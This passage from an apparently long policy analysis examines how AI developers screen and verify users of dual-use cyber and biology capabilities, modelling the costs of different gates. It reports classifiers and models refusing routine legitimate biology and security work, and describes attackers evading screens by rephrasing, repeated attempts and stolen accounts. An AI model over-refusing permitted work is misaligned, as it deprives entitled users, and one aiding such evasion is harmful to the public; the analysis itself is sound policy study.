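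One of the researchers, Tim Becker, argued that the blocks mostly affect defenders, because serious attackers run their own models. Some probably do, but not all. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 espionage campaign in which attackers, probably working for a government, used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations.

After Fable 5 launched, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told the security publication CSO that the model had sent his routine work to Opus 4.8. That work included basic forensics and responding to break-ins, which are mostly defensive. His early tests suggest that the classifier was detecting the subject of cybersecurity more than any sign of harm, though one expert's tests can't establish an error rate.

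Anthropic's tests suggest that most unnecessary blocks come from the classifiers rather than the model's own caution, although the tests covered many subjects besides cybersecurity and biology. Without the additional safeguards, Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests on sensitive subjects made through the developer interface and 0.34% of those made through the consumer website.

Biologists had stronger grounds for complaint, since Anthropic had intentionally blocked nearly their whole field. In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist wrote that the screens blocked even the simplest questions, including ones about personal health and undergraduate coursework. The biologist also objected that outsiders can't inspect the tests Anthropic uses to justify the restrictions, and described apparent mistakes in one of the company's public biology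 benchmarks. Mistakes in a separate benchmark don't show that the risk assessments are wrong, but the complaint about secrecy is fair. A developer that publishes neither its tests nor its miss rate is asking biologists to take the need for such broad restrictions on trust. Anthropic does have a reason to keep some details private, since a detailed test of weapons-related skills could help an attacker.

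Some legitimate users looked for alternatives. The founder of a company that routes customers' requests to different AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). If legitimate users move to a model with weaker screens, the developer loses customers without improving safety. Malicious users can move too, as methamphetamine producers did.

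### The case for releasing early with broad screens

Anthropic accepted so many false positives because building a more precise classifier would, by its estimate, have delayed the general release by weeks or months. It also judged that misuse of Fable 5 in biology could be catastrophic, because its tests showed that the model could give a would-be weapon maker abilities available nowhere else.

The argument is strong but limited. A biologist whose questions all go to a weaker model is no worse off than if Anthropic had delayed Fable 5, and most other people get to use it sooner. Suppose 95 of every 100 users gain $20 a week from the new model and the other five are completely blocked from it. Releasing it eight weeks early is worth $15,200 to the 95 and leaves the other five no worse off than waiting would.

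That comparison is weaker if the developer is slow to narrow the screen after the launch. The screen's handling of everyday biology improved after about two months, but in September most professional researchers were still waiting for an access programme. The retrained cyber classifier also made things worse for programmers who had already been using the model. And Anthropic had a commercial reason to launch early, having confidentially filed to go public just over a week before.

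### Suspending accounts that look suspicious

OpenAI also screens for suspicious patterns of activity and can act against the account as well as the request. Its *Cybersecurity checks* sets out the rules for businesses that use its most cyber-capable models through its API, the interface that lets other software call a model. If suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI can temporarily cut off access while it reviews the case. The page refers to a seven-day period, and OpenAI tells customers to contact support if they need access back sooner.

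A single flag can affect many people. If a business doesn't give OpenAI a separate identifier for each user, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation. With identifiers, it may suspend only the user concerned, after warnings and a human review. Suppose one person gets a whole firm of 200 suspended for a week. If the other 199 each value a year's access at $1,000, as the average legitimate user does in the running example, they lose about $3,800 in total. The loss could be far higher if the firm was dealing with an attack at the time.

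Individual users can get past the screen in some cases by being verified. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks for a working exploit for a known flaw in React, software that many websites use. ChatGPT may flag the conversation and suggest that the user rephrase the request or join Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's programme for verified security workers. In other cases, the model declines to write the exploit but offers a defensive alternative, such as a tool that checks whether a website runs the vulnerable version.

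Rephrasing is as easy for an attacker as for a defender, so of these two suggestions only verification makes misuse harder.

OpenAI expects the API checks to affect a small portion of traffic and acknowledges that they may flag some legitimate work. Its page doesn't give figures for how many suspensions were mistaken, how many customers appealed or how many got their access back early. The number of appeals would be an imperfect measure of error, because some legitimate users wait out the week-long suspension or leave instead of appealing, and some attackers appeal.

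### Predicting a user's age

OpenAI uses the same combination of prediction and verification to identify children. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. The model uses the user's stated age, the age of the account, the times of day the user is usually active and changes in use over time. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, it may also use the general topics the user discusses. When the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies its restrictions for teenagers, which limit content such as graphic violence and sexual role play.

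An adult whom the system wrongly places in the restricted teenage version can keep using it or prove their age. To prove it, they send a selfie or a government identity document to Persona, an outside company that deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI then stops predicting that person's age. Until someone has proved their age, the prediction can change at any time, so a person who has used the adult version for months may be moved to the teenage one.

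The check also sorts people by effort, since an adult can pass it in a few minutes, while a teenager would have to borrow an identity or fool the camera. Some adults will still refuse on principle. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that adults were ending up in the teenage version and were worried about giving up privacy to get out. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI told users that the check was "a privacy compromise for adults" but worthwhile.

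Unlike the screens for dangerous requests, OpenAI's age prediction has a reported miss rate. According to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, the system classified roughly 12% of minors as adults. With about 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be about 12 million minors. OpenAI's two pages on the system don't give the share of adults it misclassifies as minors, but even a 1% rate would affect a million of every 100 million adults.

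Age should be much easier to predict than malicious intent. Minors are common, so developers have many examples to learn from, and most minors have no reason to disguise their habits. An identity document can also settle a doubtful case, whereas a virologist who is wrongly flagged can prove their name and employer but not what they intend to do. A system that still misses about one in eight minors gives little reason to expect that developers could find a few attackers from their account activity.

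## What AI verification programmes demand and whom they leave out

Legitimate users whose work keeps triggering an automated screen can ask the developer to relax it for them. By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each had a verification programme for cybersecurity and at least one for biology. Approved users get fewer refusals, a more capable model, or both.

Anthropic blocks most cyber work in its public models because it is dual-use, according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Anthropic allows security professionals it has verified to do more of this work.

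### Anthropic's three tiers for security work

Anthropic's help page for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, describes three tiers of access. Defense Access covers work such as responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Red Team Access adds attacking systems with the owner's permission and writing exploits for those tests. Specialized Access allows a few organisations to test critical systems such as power grids and flight software.

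| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Evidence beyond identity | A description of the work | A record of security testing | Authority to test critical systems, and reasons Red Team Access isn't enough |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of high demand | None |

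Individuals have to show a physical government photo ID, such as a passport or driving licence, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. Someone applying on behalf of an organisation also gives its legal name, address and business registration number.

A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with one strong piece of evidence, such as a professional accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, a public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without such evidence needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, and at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. It also needs a client reference or a redacted document from a job in the past year. An in-house team has to show that its company has a serious security programme and that someone with authority approves each test in advance.

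Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a certification directory, and usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot. Certificates and past credits are stronger evidence because they take work to earn, and honest testers often already have them. A year-old company registration is weaker evidence, since an organised group could register one and wait, or buy an old company.

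Members must also let Anthropic keep records of their use, unless they have an exemption. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the arrangement as a trade in which security specialists accept closer monitoring in return for models without their usual filters. The records make the identity check a stronger deterrent. The loss of privacy is probably greatest for firms that handle their clients' undisclosed security flaws.

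### OpenAI's two tiers and the hardware key

OpenAI calls its cyber programme Daybreak. Daybreak Blue covers much the same defensive work as Anthropic's Defense tier, and Daybreak Red is for advanced authorised testing and vulnerability research. OpenAI accepts individuals only for Blue, with a few exceptions that are not open to applications.

An individual needs a paid ChatGPT plan and a hardware security key to get trusted cyber access from OpenAI. The key is a small device that stores a sign-in credential nobody can copy. OpenAI doesn't accept a credential stored on a phone or in a password manager, and it rejects two models of key by name. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that existing members had until September 1 to comply, but OpenAI's later guidance gives October 1.

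Persona runs the identity check, which includes a government ID and what Biometric Update calls "device health". Applicants need the paid plan and the key before they can start the check, so they pay without knowing whether they will get in. Like an unpredictable review, this uncertainty is more likely to deter legitimate users than determined attackers.

OpenAI could reduce this problem by checking identity first and requiring the key only before it turns on access. But under the present order, the account is already well protected when OpenAI links it to a person.

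The companies also give verified individuals different access. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and some earlier models, but not on OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which require Red. An independent researcher in Anthropic's Defense tier can use Claude Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic limits the tasks they can use it for.

Even within Red, an organisation needs separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber and has to connect from internet addresses it has registered with OpenAI. OpenAI tells customers that no contract or purchase guarantees access.

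### Biology programmes built around institutions

Biologists have fewer ways to get access. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced in August 2026 that researchers in biology and chemistry would still be limited to the company's Opus models, because its Fable models blocked professional biology and drug development. It also offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to academic and non-profit laboratories, but laboratories with these subscriptions would still not get Claude's best help with biology.

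Anthropic was also working with the US government on a programme to give life-science professionals access to its Mythos models. It had enrolled the first participants but did not state the entry requirements. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the latest of these models is now available to vetted organisations for life-science research as well as cybersecurity. Approval for one field doesn't carry over to the other, so a team with permission to test a power grid still faces the ordinary biology safeguards.

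OpenAI has one programme for biology research with its main models and another for GPT-Rosalind, a series of models trained for the life sciences. Both admit only organisations. According to OpenAI's *Request access*, applicants for GPT-Rosalind must show that their research has a clear public benefit, that they have controls against misuse by their own staff, and that a named person is accountable for safety. The person who submits the form then shows a government ID and gives basic information about the organisation.

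OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains why the company vets these users so carefully. OpenAI trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and doesn't run automated monitors that block dangerous answers as the model writes them. The model should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, and OpenAI looks for misuse afterwards. But vetting is the main safeguard, and a malicious person who passed it could get a lot of help before anyone noticed.

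GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is only somewhat better than the ordinary GPT-5.5. It scored 63.4% on OpenAI's test of life-science research tasks, compared with 58.8% for GPT-5.5, and 53.3% compared with 44.1% on a test of fixing errors in laboratory procedures. A biologist whom OpenAI turns away probably loses more because GPT-5.5 still refuses some requests than because it is less capable.

For its main models, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks customers to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct and a named person who watches for insider threats. They must tell OpenAI about suspected misuse within 24 hours. They also agree to cover third-party claims if someone using their access violates the terms.

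This last promise costs careless institutions more than careful ones. If the chance of a $1 million claim is 1 in 10,000 for a well-run laboratory and 1 in 100 for a careless one, the expected cost is $100 for the first and $10,000 for the second. But a front company with no assets loses nothing by making the promise, since it could never pay. The promise might also keep out an honest start-up that a single claim would bankrupt.

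Holding a real scientific post does not prove good intentions either. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. An employment check might well have passed scientists like these.

### What each requirement does

The table sorts the main requirements by what they mostly do, although many have more than one effect.

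| Requirement | Where it applies | Main function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government ID, sometimes a selfie | Anthropic's cyber programme, Daybreak Blue for individuals, GPT-Rosalind | Verification |
| Business registration, certificates, public credits | Anthropic's Red Team tier | Verification |
| Description of the work or intended use | Both cyber programmes, OpenAI's biology programmes | Prediction |
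| Retention of records | Anthropic's cyber programme | Prediction after admission, and a trail for investigators |
| Hardware keys, strong sign-in, short-lived passwords for software | Daybreak Blue for individuals, Anthropic's cyber programme | Account security |
| Limits on the number of users | Anthropic's Red Team and Specialized tiers | Account security |
| Paid plan | Daybreak Blue for individuals, Anthropic's cyber programme | A price |
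| Waiting for a decision | All programmes | Ordeal |

Neither company seems to have added a burden just to deter people. The closest thing to an ordeal is the wait for a decision, which is probably a side effect of limited staff. Anthropic eases the wait by giving applicants for a higher tier access to any lower tier they qualify for while it reviews the rest of their application.

Account security has a different purpose from the other requirements. A hardware key makes an account much harder to steal, but it is not evidence that the owner is honest.

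Limiting the number of users also reduces the risk of account theft. Suppose each approved account has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others. With 25 accounts, the chance of at least one theft is 22%. With 75 it is 53%, and with 1,000 a theft is almost certain. If better sign-in security reduced the risk for each account to 0.1%, the chance for 75 accounts would fall to about 7%.

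Anthropic requires Red Team organisations to attest that they use company-controlled devices, restrict outgoing network connections and run background checks. Meeting these requirements may be expensive for an honest firm, and a dishonest firm can lie about meeting them. Controls that Anthropic enforces through its own software are more reliable. For example, a workspace in its developer console doesn't get Red Team Access until the customer has turned off API keys, the passwords that programs use to connect to a model.

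### Judgements about countries, customers and benefits

Once a developer knows who an applicant is, it still has to decide whether to trust them. In October 2026, under an earlier version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic considered the legal environment where an organisation operates, the risk that someone would divert the capability, and the risk that someone could compel the organisation to give up its access. It was also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

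These are predictions about what might happen around the applicant. An honest security firm could still be a poor risk if its government can order it to hand over its account. The firm can't remove that risk by sending more documents, and might have to move to another country to do so. Wrongful refusals of this kind will therefore mostly affect people in particular countries.

The page no longer includes the list, so applicants can't tell from it whether the same factors apply. Anthropic still reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies.

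Alongside identity, risk and intended use, OpenAI considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Greater ability raises *V* in the threshold formula. With $1 million of harm at stake, the developer could accept a chance of up to about 0.1% that an applicant is malicious if their access is worth $1,000, and up to about 9% if it is worth $100,000 because their work protects many other people.

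That is reasonable when the benefits are easy to measure, but while a large company can point to millions of customers, the volunteer who maintains a small piece of shared code may not know how many products depend on it. An attacker can also exaggerate a project's benefits more easily than fake a passport.

### Independent testers and outside customers

A freelance penetration tester can't get either company's higher tier as an individual. Neither company gives a reason on its programme pages, but both expect organisations to control who uses the access, and a person working alone has nobody to supervise them. A freelancer who registers a business can apply for Anthropic's Red Team tier. A one-person firm can't meet that tier's requirement for two certified testers but may qualify with a recent CVE credit in the firm's name.

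Small organisations often hire outside firms to test their systems. A hospital that does this can't apply to Anthropic for Red Team Access on the firm's behalf. The firm has to qualify for the tier itself and then get separate approval to do security work for customers, which takes about another week. Its customers may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed.

Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products that let customers write their own prompts. OpenAI lets approved users test someone else's systems with explicit permission, but they can't build Daybreak into a product or share it with customers. It refers firms that want to do so to a separate partner programme.

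These limits make sense because the developer has vetted the firm but not its customers. If a firm with 500 customers let each of them prompt the model, one approval would give 500 unvetted organisations access. But small organisations are the most likely to depend on such products, since they can't afford a security team.

### Refusals that applicants can't contest

OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. It tells people in excluded regions that it can't approve them under its current requirements, although they can still use ChatGPT. It also refuses everyone under 18, including students skilled enough to find real flaws.

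Someone who fails OpenAI's identity check may get another attempt, but OpenAI's support staff can't overrule the result or explain the checks. This secrecy may hinder attackers, but it can also make a simple mistake, such as a misread document, look like a final judgement to an honest applicant. Anthropic lets unsuccessful applicants try again after seven days and encourages those with stronger evidence to do so.

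OpenAI has also removed people because of its own mistake. After correcting a technical fault in its verification process, it withdrew access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and apologised for the disruption. Users had to apply again under the current requirements, with no guarantee of regaining access. OpenAI did not say how many accounts had lost access.

The fault may have let in people whom OpenAI hadn't properly checked, in which case checking them again was reasonable. Removing everyone first was safer if the accounts were dangerous, but it made users pay for OpenAI's error. If 1,000 of the legitimate users in the running example lost access for two weeks, they would lose about $38,000 in total. If 10% of them never reapplied, the loss would grow by about $100,000 over a full year. OpenAI could have avoided much of this loss by giving people with no sign of misuse a few weeks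 to verify again before removing them.

Users can also lose access by changing their security settings. If a user removes their last qualifying hardware key, OpenAI can withdraw Daybreak, and the user must repeat the identity check to get it back. A user who loses every key and every recovery code may lose the whole account permanently. These rules stop a thief from talking support staff into resetting an account, but they will also shut out some careless legitimate users, much as Indiana's renewal process did.

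### The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026

The broadest exclusion so far came from a government order. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government applied export controls to both models. Anthropic had to deny access to foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

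The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on June 26, while other partners in Project Glasswing, both American and foreign, had to wait. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

The identity checks in today's programmes would not fully solve this problem. Anthropic accepts a driving licence as proof of identity, but a licence usually doesn't show citizenship. Verifying a company doesn't establish each employee's nationality either.

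If all the legitimate users in the running example lost access for 19 days, as users of Fable 5 did, they would lose about $5.2 million in total. If 40% of them were American, checking everyone's nationality in advance would let the Americans keep access, saving them about $2.1 million. The $20 identity check would cost all legitimate users roughly the same amount, so preparing for one such order would barely pay for itself.

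Nationality is also a poor predictor of malice. Suppose 60,000 of the 100,000 applicants are foreign nationals, including 16 of the 20 malicious ones. Then 1 in 3,750 foreign applicants is malicious, compared with 1 in 5,000 of all applicants. A permanent ban on foreign nationals would cost the legitimate users among them about $60 million a year. Some of the 16 could still get in with a stolen American identity, and the ban would not affect the four malicious Americans.

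A government may have reasons for such a rule that are unrelated to individual risk, such as keeping a strategic advantage over other countries. Whatever the reason, the rule also excludes legitimate users abroad. A foreign hospital that relied on a restricted model for its security could lose access overnight because of a decision by a government that isn't accountable to it.

The US government still helps decide who gets the highest levels of access. It takes part in Anthropic's reviews for the Specialized tier and is helping set up the company's life-science programme. Anthropic said in October that it was working with the government to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and elsewhere.

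Some of the evidence Anthropic accepts is also easier to get in certain countries. Two of the accreditations it names for testing firms, CHECK and FedRAMP, are British and American government schemes. Wybitul foresaw this problem with certificates that only some countries issue. Firms elsewhere can instead use a CVE credit or membership of an international security forum, so the rule makes access harder for them but does not exclude them.

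### Large and small organisations

Large organisations can spread the cost of a requirement over more people. Suppose meeting the security rules for Red Team Access costs any firm $30,000. That is $400 per tester for a team of 75, but $10,000 for a team of three. Many large companies already have managed devices and background checks, so their extra cost may be close to zero.

Anthropic also gave some large organisations a head start by moving existing members of Project Glasswing into the Specialized tier without requiring them to seek approval again for current models. Newcomers face an in-depth review with no target date. Keeping existing members avoided interrupting important security work, but it means Anthropic chose some of the firms in the most trusted group before it had published any requirements for applicants.

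OpenAI's first access programme for the life sciences, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, had a similar bias because it was open only to select institutions that already had service agreements with the company. OpenAI acknowledged that its ordinary safeguards could create "high friction for some researchers" doing beneficial work. A small laboratory without a service agreement was still subject to those safeguards and could not apply to the programme.

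Developers can help some of these people without giving them access. In October, Anthropic (2026) began offering free, regular security scans to open-source projects. It also started a programme that provides models and on-site engineers to the people who protect power, water and transport systems. Anthropic acknowledged that both groups had long been severely short of resources.

A scan avoids many of the problems of an access gate. A volunteer who maintains a project doesn't need two certified testers or a year-old company, because Anthropic runs the model and hands over the findings. Anthropic still has to make sure the findings go to the real maintainer, because an attacker could use them. The volunteer also has to find time to fix the flaws. And a scan can't replace access for someone whose work is unpredictable, such as an engineer responding to a break-in.

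### Figures the developers haven't published

Neither company's programme pages list how many people have applied, been approved, been refused or given up partway through, or how many approved users later misused their access. By contrast, the US programme for people who handle dangerous pathogens publishes its approvals and refusals every year, with the reason for each refusal.

The best published figures concern the benefits of access. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic expects the true effect to be at least five times larger, because the data came from a survey of a limited number of partners. These figures are strong evidence that access is valuable to the organisations that have it, but they do not show how many flaws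 others would have found if Anthropic had admitted them, or how many suitable applicants it turned away.

An approval rate alone could be misleading. If 1,000 legitimate people start an application, 600 finish it and the developer approves 540, the developer could truthfully report that it approves 90% of completed applications, although 46% of those who started never got access. To find out whether small organisations drop out more often, the developer would have to record where each applicant stopped and compare the results by size and country. It could do this without publishing anything that helped an attacker.

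Misuse by approved users is harder to measure, because the developer can count only the cases it discovers. It could still report how many verified accounts it suspended for confirmed misuse, how it discovered each case, and whether the person had used a false identity, stolen someone's account or passed every check under their own name. A stolen account would call for better account security, while misuse by someone who passed under their own name would show that the developer had identified them correctly but misjudged them.

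## Comparing gate designs on the same numbers

The table below compares screens, ordeals and identity checks, alone and in combination, on the running example. It uses the screen that flags 95% of malicious users and 1% of legitimate ones, and the $20 identity check that deters 15 of the 20 malicious users.

| Design | Malicious users admitted | Cost to legitimate users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse the flagged | 1 | $1.0 million |
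| $200 ordeal | 20 | $19 million |
| Verify everyone | 5 | $2.0 million |
| Verify only the flagged | about 5.75 | $0.02 million |
| Verify everyone, then refuse the flagged | 0.25 | $3.0 million |

If the developer verifies only the flagged, the one malicious user whom the screen misses gets in without showing any identification. The other 19 have to verify, and a quarter of them have stolen identities or a government's backing, so the expected number admitted is

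1 + (19 × 5/20) = 5.75

The screen also flags about 1,000 legitimate users. At $20 each, the check costs them about $20,000 in total.

If the developer verifies everyone and then refuses anyone the screen flags, five malicious users apply and the screen misses 5% of them, so 0.25 malicious users get access on average. The identity check costs legitimate users about $2.0 million. The screen refuses 1% of the 98,980 legitimate users who remain. These 990 people lose access worth about $1,010 each, which adds $1.0 million to the cost.

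Developers already use versions of the cheapest design. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* reports that Anthropic began asking for identification as part of an appeals process for flagged accounts. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* also pairs automated monitors with verification.

Both combined designs assume that the screen is as likely to flag someone with a stolen identity as any other malicious user. That is probably too optimistic, because a group that can steal a convincing identity may also know how to behave like an ordinary customer. In the worst case, the one malicious user the screen misses is also one of the five who can get past the identity check. Using both checks would then admit one malicious user, the same number as the screen alone, and the identity check would cost legitimate users $2 million without keeping out any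 more malicious users.

### How much harm justifies each design

Let *H* be the expected harm from admitting one malicious user. If one in a thousand would succeed in doing $1 billion of damage and the rest would fail, *H* is $1 million. The total cost of a design is

cost to legitimate users + (malicious users admitted × *H*)

Refusing flagged users costs legitimate users $0.98 million more than verifying flagged users does, but it admits 4.75 fewer malicious users, so it is better when *H* is above about $0.2 million ($0.98 million ÷ 4.75). Also verifying everyone else costs another $1.99 million and keeps out another 0.75 malicious users, so it is worthwhile only when *H* is above about $2.65 million.

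The ordeal is never the best design, since it admits as many malicious users as having no gate. Verifying everyone without using the screen is never best either, because refusing flagged users admits fewer malicious users at half the cost. A developer should have no gate if *H* is below about $1,400, and should withhold the capability from everyone if *H* is above about $390 million.

Misuse that could kill people probably falls well above the $2.65 million line, unless the attacker is very unlikely to succeed. Much ordinary cybercrime would fall below it.

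### When attackers learn to pass the screen

These results depend on a very good screen. If malicious users learn to look ordinary and the screen catches only half of them, refusing flagged users admits 10 malicious users, verifying only flagged users admits 12.5, and using both checks admits 2.5. Verifying everyone still admits 5, because it doesn't use the screen. The effects on legitimate users stay the same.

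| Design | Best when the screen catches 95% | Best when the screen catches 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verify only the flagged | *H* below about $0.2 million | *H* below about $0.26 million |
| Refuse the flagged | $0.2 million to $2.65 million | Never |
| Verify everyone | Never | $0.26 million to $0.4 million |
| Verify everyone, then refuse the flagged | Above $2.65 million | Above $0.4 million |

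Verification gains an advantage over screening because changing how an account is used doesn't change whose name is on it. A malicious user who learns to ask harmless-looking questions can get past the screen, but still risks prison if the police can trace an attack to their passport.

Repeated attempts have much the same effect as a weaker screen, since an attacker who tries 14 times has about a 50% chance of getting past even the 95% screen. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes repeated attempts by three Chinese AI companies, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned.

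If every applicant has to verify, each new attempt requires a new identity. Suppose each of the 20 malicious users can make 14 attempts without verification but only one with it. Then using both checks is the best design for any *H* above about $0.24 million.

Attackers can adapt to verification too. If stolen identities became cheap enough for 15 of the 20 malicious users to pass the check, while the screen still caught 95% of malicious users, refusing flagged users would be best from about $0.07 million to about $8 million. A developer should therefore find out which of its checks attackers are currently better at beating.

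### Benefits to other people

The table leaves out people whom legitimate users protect, such as a hospital's patients.

Suppose that for every dollar a legitimate user gains, other people gain nine. Refusing flagged users then costs about $10 million instead of $1 million. Verifying only flagged users still costs about $20,000, since almost everyone completes a $20 check. Refusing flagged users is now best only between about $2.1 million and $2.8 million, a much narrower range than before.

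Identity checks look worse if the people with the least to gain personally do the most for others, as could easily be true of volunteers who maintain widely used software. If each legitimate user's work were worth $10,000 to other people, however little the user gained from it, other people would lose $10 million in benefits when 1,000 users gave up on the check. The cost of verifying everyone would then rise from $2 million to $12 million.

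### Users with little money

Measuring the value of access by what people would give up for it understates its value to those who have little to give up. A student who can spare only $50 counts as valuing access at $50, even if access would transform their research.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues found that weighting people by need can change how a programme should divide its budget. They simulated cash transfers in Ethiopia using a survey of 4,694 households. Collecting data on a household cost $13, and each transfer was $100. The simulated programme had data on 20% of households and paid 5% of them. This divided the budget well between data and transfers if the aim was to reach as many households below the poverty line as possible. But if gains to the poorest counted for more, the programme should have spent more on data and less on adding recipients.

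Under the weights they used, an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to a household that consumes half as much. On that scale, a $20 check burdens a researcher living on half a colleague's income as much as a $160 check would burden the colleague.

If the screen flagged poorer users as often as anyone else, the weights would raise the cost of every design by a similar proportion, and the harm from misuse would have to be greater to justify each one. But a screen might flag poorer users more often, perhaps because they have no institutional email address or share a computer, and that would count against a design that refuses flagged users.

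### Shared and stolen accounts

A gate checks the applicant, but someone else may later use the account. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper presenting a set of questions for testing which biology requests AI models refuse, lists shared credentials and faked identities among the main obstacles to giving verified researchers wider access.

The release of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic first gave to selected companies, illustrates the problem. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a few people in a private chat group got into the model on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for a contractor to Anthropic, and the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about the company's past practices. They reportedly didn't use it for cyberattacks. Anthropic had given access to only about 40 companies,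 but one security executive estimated that thousands of people inside those companies could use the model.

Suppose half of the malicious users a gate would otherwise keep out get in by buying, borrowing or stealing an approved account. Refusing flagged users then lets in about 10.5 malicious users in total, and using both checks lets in about 10.1. Adding the identity check to the screen now keeps out only 0.4 more malicious users, so it is justified only if *H* is above about $5.3 million.

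If better account security reduced the share who obtain an account from half to a quarter, the two checks together would let in about 5.2 malicious users. That is nearly five fewer than without the better security, a much larger reduction than the second check achieves.

OpenAI requires sign-in protection for individuals in its cyber programme, but its *Advanced Account Security* lets organisations attest instead that their own sign-in system resists phishing. According to OpenAI, someone who recovers an account with a backup key has to wait 48 hours. The wait gives the owner time to notice a thief, and it affects honest users only if they lose their usual keys.

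### Rival models without a gate

Malicious users may not need the restricted model if they can download one that is nearly as good. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was the best downloadable model for cyber tasks. It was four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for earlier downloadable models.

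The safeguards on these models don't offer much protection. Toh and Jain cite research in which people removed the safety training from a large downloadable model for less than $200.

A gate can still delay access to dangerous capabilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, performed significantly below the newest frontier models. Its developer planned to make it downloadable within days of its July launch.

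Suppose an equally capable model without a gate becomes available after six months. The gate prevents only half a year's harm, and a legitimate user whom it refuses loses only half a year's access. But the identity check still costs $20, so adding it to the screen would be worthwhile only if each malicious user would do more than about $5.3 million of harm in a full year. One way to avoid this problem is to let people who have passed the check use the next restricted model without repeating it.

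### Making verification cheaper

If the identity check cost $5 instead of $20, verifying everyone would cost legitimate users about $0.5 million. Adding the check to the 95% screen would be worthwhile when *H* was above about $0.67 million, rather than $2.65 million.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* said that verification typically took less than five minutes. For someone whose time is worth $60 an hour, that is at most $5 of time. The other $15 in the example would have to come from the loss of privacy, the trouble of finding a document or a failed attempt, and that amount would vary a lot between people.

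### Vouching by institutions

A university already knows who works in its laboratories, so it could confirm 200 researchers at once, and none of them would have to document their job. This wouldn't help malicious users if the university were genuine and checked its list carefully.

Attackers target this kind of arrangement. Anthropic reports that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its routes for education, security research and start-ups, and that it has since strengthened verification for all three.

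An institution has more reason to be careful if it has to pay for misuse. OpenAI's cyber programme, like its biology programme, requires approved customers to agree to cover third parties' claims, and the usual limits on a customer's liability don't apply. Government bodies that can't legally agree to this are exempt.

Unlimited liability could also discourage institutions from vouching for anyone they don't employ. If an outside researcher had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 million claim, vouching for them would cost the institution $100 on average and might bring it no benefit. A professional association could vouch for its members and charge them for the risk, which would give independent researchers another way to get access.

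When malicious users are rare, a clean record is weak evidence that an institution screens its staff well, and so a weak reason to exempt it from individual checks. If one user in 5,000 is malicious, a randomly chosen group of 1,000 people has an 82% chance of containing none. Some American health insurers waive individual checks for doctors whose requests they nearly always approve, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). That makes sense when unjustified requests are common enough to show up in a doctor's record.

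### Refundable deposits

A deposit costs honest users much less than a fee, because they get it back. If money earns 5% a year, a $1,000 deposit costs an honest user $50 a year, while a user the developer catches misusing the model loses the full $1,000.

That still isn't enough to deter the malicious users in the running example. If the developer caught them 25% of the time, the deposit would have to be more than $200,000 to outweigh the $50,000 that access is worth to them. An honest user would then lose $10,000 a year in interest alone, five times the most any legitimate user would pay.

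An institution could spread that cost. A $200,000 deposit covering 500 researchers would cost $20 per person a year. It would give the institution a reason to supervise its staff, though it wouldn't deter a malicious employee, who would be risking someone else's money. It would also make it expensive to set up a fake institution to get one attacker in, but the deposit would have to be larger if the fake institution could admit several.

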